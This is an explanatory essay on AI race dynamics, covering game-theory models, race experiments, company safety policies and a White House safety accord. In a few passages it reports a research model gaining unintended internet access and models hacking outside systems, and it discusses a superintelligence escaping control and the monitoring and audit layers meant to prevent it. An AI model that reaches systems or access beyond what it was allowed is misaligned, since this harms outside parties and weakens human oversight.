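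Rendall and colleagues want governments to bring Chinese experts into international discussions of AI safety and to share solutions to alignment, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so if one country found a way to control AI and shared it, others would probably adopt it. That would remove much of the need for enforcement, unless the method carried a high safety tax (the extra money, time or lost performance needed to make a system safe), in which case a developer might accept the instructions and still not follow them.

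### Carelessness without a race

Scharre thinks the competition falls short of an arms race, but he describes it as a security dilemma, which can still leave both sides worse off. Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War, for example, came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered more as a result, and neither gained a significant advantage.

The fear of falling behind could also lead militaries to use AI before they have tested it properly. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests for a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is poor evidence about international competition. But it shows that an organisation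 with a strong interest in its people's safety can skip tests under ordinary pressure.

Financial markets have a similar problem. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that automatically stop trading when prices move too fast. Traders can accept a halt because it applies to all of them. Scharre points out that no regulator has this kind of power over states, so states would have to agree on any such measures themselves.

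He recommends better testing, openness about how it is done, and an end to official claims about an "AI arms race", because such claims encourage other countries to take shortcuts. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) had already warned that the arms race narrative reflected a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. Changing the language might reduce the pressure on developers but would not remove it, because companies that want the same customers and armies that distrust each other would still have reasons to hurry.

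### Resilience instead of restriction

If the race is overstated, governments might do better to prepare society for powerful AI than to try to stop other countries from building it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want a broad range of defences against AI risks and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

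*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

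If adopting AI is usually this slow, being the first to build a new model is worth less, and there is less reason to race. Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI company leaders overlook these obstacles because they expect superintelligence to remove them. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

An AI that automated AI research could get around many of these obstacles, because its developer could use it without waiting for hospitals or courts. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Newer models may narrow this gap, so the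 team plans to repeat the tests regularly.

Resilience has a big practical advantage over a treaty, since a country can improve its own defences without trusting, inspecting or threatening anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case limits on a few leading developers would not be enough. But resilience is much better suited to misuse and accidents that a society can survive than to a superintelligence that escapes control. It also depends on the same institutions that are slow to adopt AI. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI may take just as long to protect itself against a harmful one, and attackers can act in the meantime.

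## Whether racing is in each side's own interest

A government that is not racing towards superintelligence today could still decide that it should. Much of the debate about that decision relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* says the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma.

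Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for RAND in which either dilemma can arise. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone improves its chances. The country that gets there first benefits more than the other. If either accelerates, the model applies a penalty to both, because a catastrophe would hurt both.

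Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of coming first. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two illustrative levels of risk.

| This country | The other country | Payoff if the added risk costs 1 | Payoff if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 7 | 5 |
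| Holds back | Accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

If the risk lowers each country's payoff by 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one, so both accelerate and get 5 when they could have had 6. If the risk lowers payoffs by 3, accelerating against a careful rival gives only 5, so a country that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to accelerate. That becomes true once the risk lowers payoffs by more than 2, which is the average gain from accelerating alone (a 25-percentage-point better chance of winning, when winning is worth 8 more than losing).

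It is harder to make a treaty work in the prisoner's dilemma. A country gains 1 by cheating, so the penalty has to be more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors catch only half of all cheating. In the trust dilemma, the treaty mostly has to give each country confidence that the other is complying. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 2 divided by the harm from the risk. This threshold is 67% when the harm is 3 but only 10% when the harm is 20, so a country that fears a catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival.

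Both governments have to fear the cost, though. If the United States put it at 3 and China put it at 1, China would accelerate regardless of what the United States did. The United States would expect this and accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two governments to reach a shared assessment of the risks and to have ways to verify what each is doing.

Racing is always the best reply to racing in this model because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back after a rival has started makes no one safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the right-hand column, for example, if a second racer doubled the cost from 3 to 6, a country facing a fast rival would get 0 by racing and 1 by holding back.

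They also consider a version in which countries choose repeatedly, with some chance each round that AGI arrives, so the ordinary profits from AI matter too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, two countries that have each settled on a pace will both hold back if the careful pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the careful pace has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. A developer that speeds up usually expects to earn more before AGI arrives, so even the 0.11 threshold looks difficult to meet. Countries could instead threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. When AGI is distant, this works as long as both earn more when both are careful than when both rush, but each must be able to notice when the other cheats.

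*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that build up over time and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### How careful would the winner be?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

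A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The enmity *e* is 0 if the teams do not care who wins, and 1 if each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* reflects how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if *µ* is small, a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one.

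Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *es*, the difference between succeeding and watching a rival succeed. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

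*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

If each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's, its best safety level is

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is half the team's capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third. The chance of disaster is 67%.

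If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the two most capable teams. Suppose their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 and enmity is 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions and scores 0.4. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team would rather see its rival succeed than take such a big risk, so it keeps a safety level of 0.3, which lets the leader raise its own to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to 1.

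Averaging over all possible capabilities, with *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, whether enmity is 1 or 0.5. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is then very likely to be skilled enough to be careful.

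Knowledge can also increase the risk, and teams that know nothing are always the safest, although no real laboratory knows that little. Letting teams know about each other can lower or raise the risk, depending on the circumstances. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But with an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because skilled teams that would otherwise have been careful may discover that a rival is close behind.

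These high numbers come partly from how disaster is scored in the model. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, so risking catastrophe to win is no worse for it than losing. A government that thinks extinction would be far worse than losing to China, or to the United States, would be more careful. In the model, teams also choose only once, cannot decline to build the AI, and always lose speed by making it safer.

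### Luck and openness

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the outcome. They call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a state a larger chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when the decisiveness *m* is 1, and 99% of the time when *m* is 50.

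More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains very little by cutting its precautions when luck matters a lot. Luck also changes the effect of openness. When states can see each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and relax, while others find they are close and cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

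In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a real and public Soviet success in a close contest, and it also made the United States hurry. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

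These cases show how much mistaken beliefs can matter, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and nobody can measure how decisive the missile race was. Nobody can measure how decisive a lead in AI would be either. If a few months' lead in automated AI research would be decisive, inspectors who revealed that two countries were nearly level might make both more reckless. A treaty could reduce this problem if inspectors reported only whether each side was obeying the limits and kept its progress confidential.

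Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each state's caution then protects both, so each is tempted to leave precautions to the other. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, so its safety level *s* is 0.85. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, each state loses *C*. The uncertainty *σ* reflects how much luck affects who wins. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such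 a moratorium.

For two evenly matched states, their formulas give two thresholds. A state should pause if its rival also pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* is the boost from racing. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1, then *B* is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. So if losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.86 times as bad, both pause without needing any trust. In between, they are in a trust dilemma. At a cost of 3, for example, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a 48% chance that its rival will.

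Roussel and colleagues call these three situations preemption, safe harmony and trust. They find a fourth, subversion, when one state is well ahead. The leader is willing to pause, but the follower races because this is its only real chance to win. With a capability lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.35 and 3.56. An agreement would then mainly have to restrain the country that is behind. This partly supports Dodge and Hochberg's worry that China would cheat, though the result also depends on China not greatly fearing a loss of control.

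The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.76 and 2.16 for evenly matched states, because racing becomes a less reliable way to win. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, they become 0.81 and 5.9. Two officials who disagreed only about whether *C* was 1.5 or 1.7 could give their government opposite advice, and nobody can measure *C* that precisely.

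Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing expert warnings, new government safety institutes and polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But most of their evidence of government action dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government began describing AI development as a race. Voters' fears also affect a government's choice only as far as the government shares them or has to respond to them.

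In this model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would do so with no risk of disaster. The upper threshold depends on that chance. If pausing took a state out of the contest, the risk of disaster would be 15% whether it raced or paused, so racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large *C* was.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not stop a race

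*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds a whole theory on this point. If a disaster would hit both players equally, and is just as likely whoever goes first, its cost appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Suppose deploying AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs everyone 1,000, and otherwise gives the winner 10 and the loser nothing. Deploying first is worth

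0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495

on average, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −500. Both options are terrible, but deploying is slightly better. It would still be better if the disaster cost a million. The paper calls the conditions in which rational players go ahead despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

The argument is valid if the rival is certain to go ahead and is no more careless. But a small change in these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If waiting reduced the chance of disaster from 50% to 49%, perhaps because the rival might wait too or would use the time for testing, waiting would be worth −490 and would be the better choice. If disaster were valued at −1,000,000, waiting would be better even if it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The larger the catastrophe, the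 more certain a player has to be that its own restraint makes no difference.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries decide at the start whether to race, and restraint can be stable if racing would be harmful enough. *Strategic Preemption* begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given, which explains most of the disagreement between them. It therefore predicts that "warning shots", or disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction seems too strong, because it depends on what each government expects the other to do, and a serious accident could change those expectations.

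The paper proposes two remedies. One makes the developer liable for a disaster, at twice the loss to a single player, since two players suffer. The other makes the winner share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. No court would survive an extinction to enforce liability for it. The paper's answer is that a developer deciding whether to deploy cannot tell a disaster it would survive from one it would not, so liability would still deter it from both. This might influence a company with insurers and shareholders, but it would be much weaker against a government, which no foreign court can force to pay. Sharing the prize is more promising between states, and MIRI's agreement already includes a modest version, since members keep access to AI for permitted uses.

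### Slowing down without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without being told to. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to one and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk grows as that gap widens.

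Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced at full speed, and by 5% if they moved only as fast as safety research ("pacing"). Both would be better off pacing if racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. They may still race, since each might do even better by racing while the other paces. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only pacing is stable, at least when firms respond only to the current state of the race. The leader then stops and waits whenever it is too far ahead of safety research.

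Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing more likely. But firms that expect each other to race may still do so, even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI can advance. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model until release has time to build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to cheat.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at firms that cannot start again once they stop. Suppose further progress raises a firm's profits by 8% a year, but equal progress by its rival takes away 5 points of that. The risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. Acting together, the firms would stop after three years, when the risk reached their joint gain of 3%. Acting separately, they would continue for eight years, because until then each gains by going on even if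 the other stops. After that they have a trust problem, which they can solve if each sees immediately when the other stops.

In the model, both firms may continue forever, making disaster certain, if news of a rival's decision arrives too slowly or if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring does not always help at first, because a firm that knows it will soon find out that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping together becomes stable again only once monitoring is fast enough.

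Openness therefore looks better here than in the Armstrong model. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how reckless to be. Firms that choose continuously can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. Continuous choice seems closer to reality because AI development is ongoing, except perhaps in a final sprint too short for anyone to respond.

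Both models count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that cared about everyone else would slow down sooner. But the firms in these models, unlike real developers, know how risky each level of AI is.

### What players do in race games

People do not necessarily behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything. This risk rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending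 on the group.

The results did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rules may partly explain the first result. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race was enough to win the whole prize. That choice carried a risk of only about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group.

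The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people copied each other. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one nearly doubled. People who started with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make others later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. If the player's own last choice had been unsafe, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment should test the findings before anyone relies on them for policy.

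The game also differs from a race to superintelligence because a reckless winner could lose its own money but could not hurt the other player. The results may therefore apply more to ordinary business risks than to a catastrophe that everyone would share.

A team that includes both researchers had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people over the first five rounds.

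| Players | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's choices varied widely, while most of the models played in a narrow range of ways. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded differently to its opponents, so a model can have a similar average to people without being a good substitute for them.

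It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Small changes in the prompt could also make a large difference. When GPT-5-nano was ahead in races with three to five players, it made unsafe choices 6% of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% of the time if it described one who liked risk. None of the models was among the most capable at the end of 2026, and newer ones might track the game better. But they would still be playing a character written by someone else, so their choices would not show a government how its rival would behave.

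### Real governments

Wargames are closer to how governments make decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, people play governments and AI companies and decide over several turns what to develop and whom to cooperate with. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games and described races as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. The designers decide in advance how powerful and dangerous AI can become, so a bad ending partly reflects their expectations. Players also know that they won't lose office or have their country bombed if they choose badly.

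A real government is made up of several players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues accept that an American president also has to win elections, and that a decision that helps win the next one may harm the country later. A finance ministry that wants tax revenue and an army that wants better weapons may put very different values on winning the race. Even if every official agreed that the country was in a trust dilemma, they could still disagree about how far to trust the other side, which the mathematics does not determine.

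The models for states also assume that a government chooses how fast its country develops AI. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that countries guide their companies' choices and can always speed up development by shifting resources away from reducing risk. In the United States, private companies make most of those choices.

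## Whether companies hold back when competitors do not

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has them. The policies began as voluntary promises, and each company can still rewrite its own. OpenAI did so in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, both partly because of what competitors might do.

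### OpenAI's exception for a careless competitor

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers the ability of AI models to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and improve AI itself. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that could make an existing danger of this kind significantly worse. If a model could create an entirely new danger, OpenAI promises safeguards during development too.

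In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI argues in the framework that such a release could make the world more dangerous and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm what the competitor had done, announce the change publicly, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more careful than the competitor.

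This reasoning works fairly well for weapons, because a terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. The reasoning works much less well for AI that improves itself, because every uncontrolled system is a separate chance of disaster. OpenAI's conditions should rule out an adjustment in that case, but OpenAI decides whether they do. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

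OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its competitor prevents the worst kind of spiral, because two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. The promise still allows OpenAI's safeguards to fall most of the way to those of the least careful developer.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause training under some conditions. As quoted by PC Gamer, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than the company's safety procedures. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

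Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists precautions the company thinks the whole industry should take, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that no developer has yet been in this position. Anthropic was preparing for pressure it expected, and the policy does not cite any particular release by a rival.

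Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Stronger models are available before such trials finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, no company acting alone could achieve the strictest security the old policy might have required, and RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

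A company with no competitors would have had some of these problems too, but it could have waited for the laboratory trial to finish, or for better security, before training its next model. Competition meant that a company that waited could fall behind.

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its competitors do:

- If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
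- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors. None of its promises to delay covers the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Its promises resemble the strategy of a player in a trust dilemma, who holds back if the others do. They also require strong evidence about competitors, who have reasons to keep it private.

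Anthropic replaced the old promise with safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong", and reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic had met the earlier safety requirements alone, at what it called reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels it expected to cost much more.

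### Pauses and weaker models

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work for safety reasons. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

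OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. Eleven days is about 5% of the seven-month American lead over China that Finke estimates, though it may matter more against closer American competitors. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI kept selling products and, on 29 September, presented a large set of new ones, including a personal assistant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

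These are examples of a company slowing down without a treaty or a law. But the September pause followed a failure, and Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI seems to have stopped because of an accident, after warnings had failed to persuade it. That is a poor basis for dealing with a superintelligence, because stopping after the first serious accident might be too late.

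The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

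Moonshot probably lost few sales, since most customers do not buy a model to attack computers. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot's choice shows that a company under heavy competition will give up an ability for the sake of safety when that ability matters little to its customers. A control method that made a model worse at programming or research would be a much harder test of that willingness.

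### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that companies developing frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
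2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Its text leaves open the possibility of making these measures law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

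Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices. The outside auditor and the board committee could still make it harder for executives to ignore a warning from their own staff. Their influence will depend partly on whether anyone else sees their findings, and the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

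### Three labs racing, and three labs under one rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to study why labs develop AI as fast as they do and whether the accord would slow them. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research, a share *x* on making its AI systems more capable, and the rest on serving customers.

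Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*))

months. If a lab uses half its compute for capability research, this comes to 18 months. Cutting the share to a quarter adds only about four months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

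The danger of a catastrophe grows as models become more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous stages, but it also keeps them at each stage for longer. In Gan's main case, the added knowledge reduces the danger more than the added time increases it. *V* is the reduction in total danger if all the labs take one month longer.

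Now suppose one lab considers finishing a month earlier. It earns its profits sooner, which is worth *r*, or 0.25%. It also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as leadership of the market. With *N* labs, this is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *κ* measures how much a head start helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. By speeding up alone, the lab adds only *V*/*N* to the danger. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

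*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

With three labs, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3%, so a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least that large. Under a common rule, all the labs finish together, so each takes the whole danger into account and none gains an advantage. Delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25%, which is about 1/33 of the racing lab's threshold.

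| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 months | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

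If only one of the three labs adopts the slow pace, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three did. The other two slow from 50% to 35% and finish about four years ahead of the careful lab. Under Gan's contest formula, the careful lab's chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1%.

The model supports Anthropic's view that restraint by one company is expensive and achieves much less than restraint by all. It does not support Anthropic's further worry that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the risk still falls from 75% to 57% when one lab pauses. However, the labs in Gan's model are all equally careful and do not share safety research. The result could be different if the lab that paused were the most careful one and the others relied on its discoveries.

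Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, then picked the value of *κ* that produces this result. The model therefore cannot show that real labs are racing this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times the hurdle under the common rule, instead of 33 times. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race.

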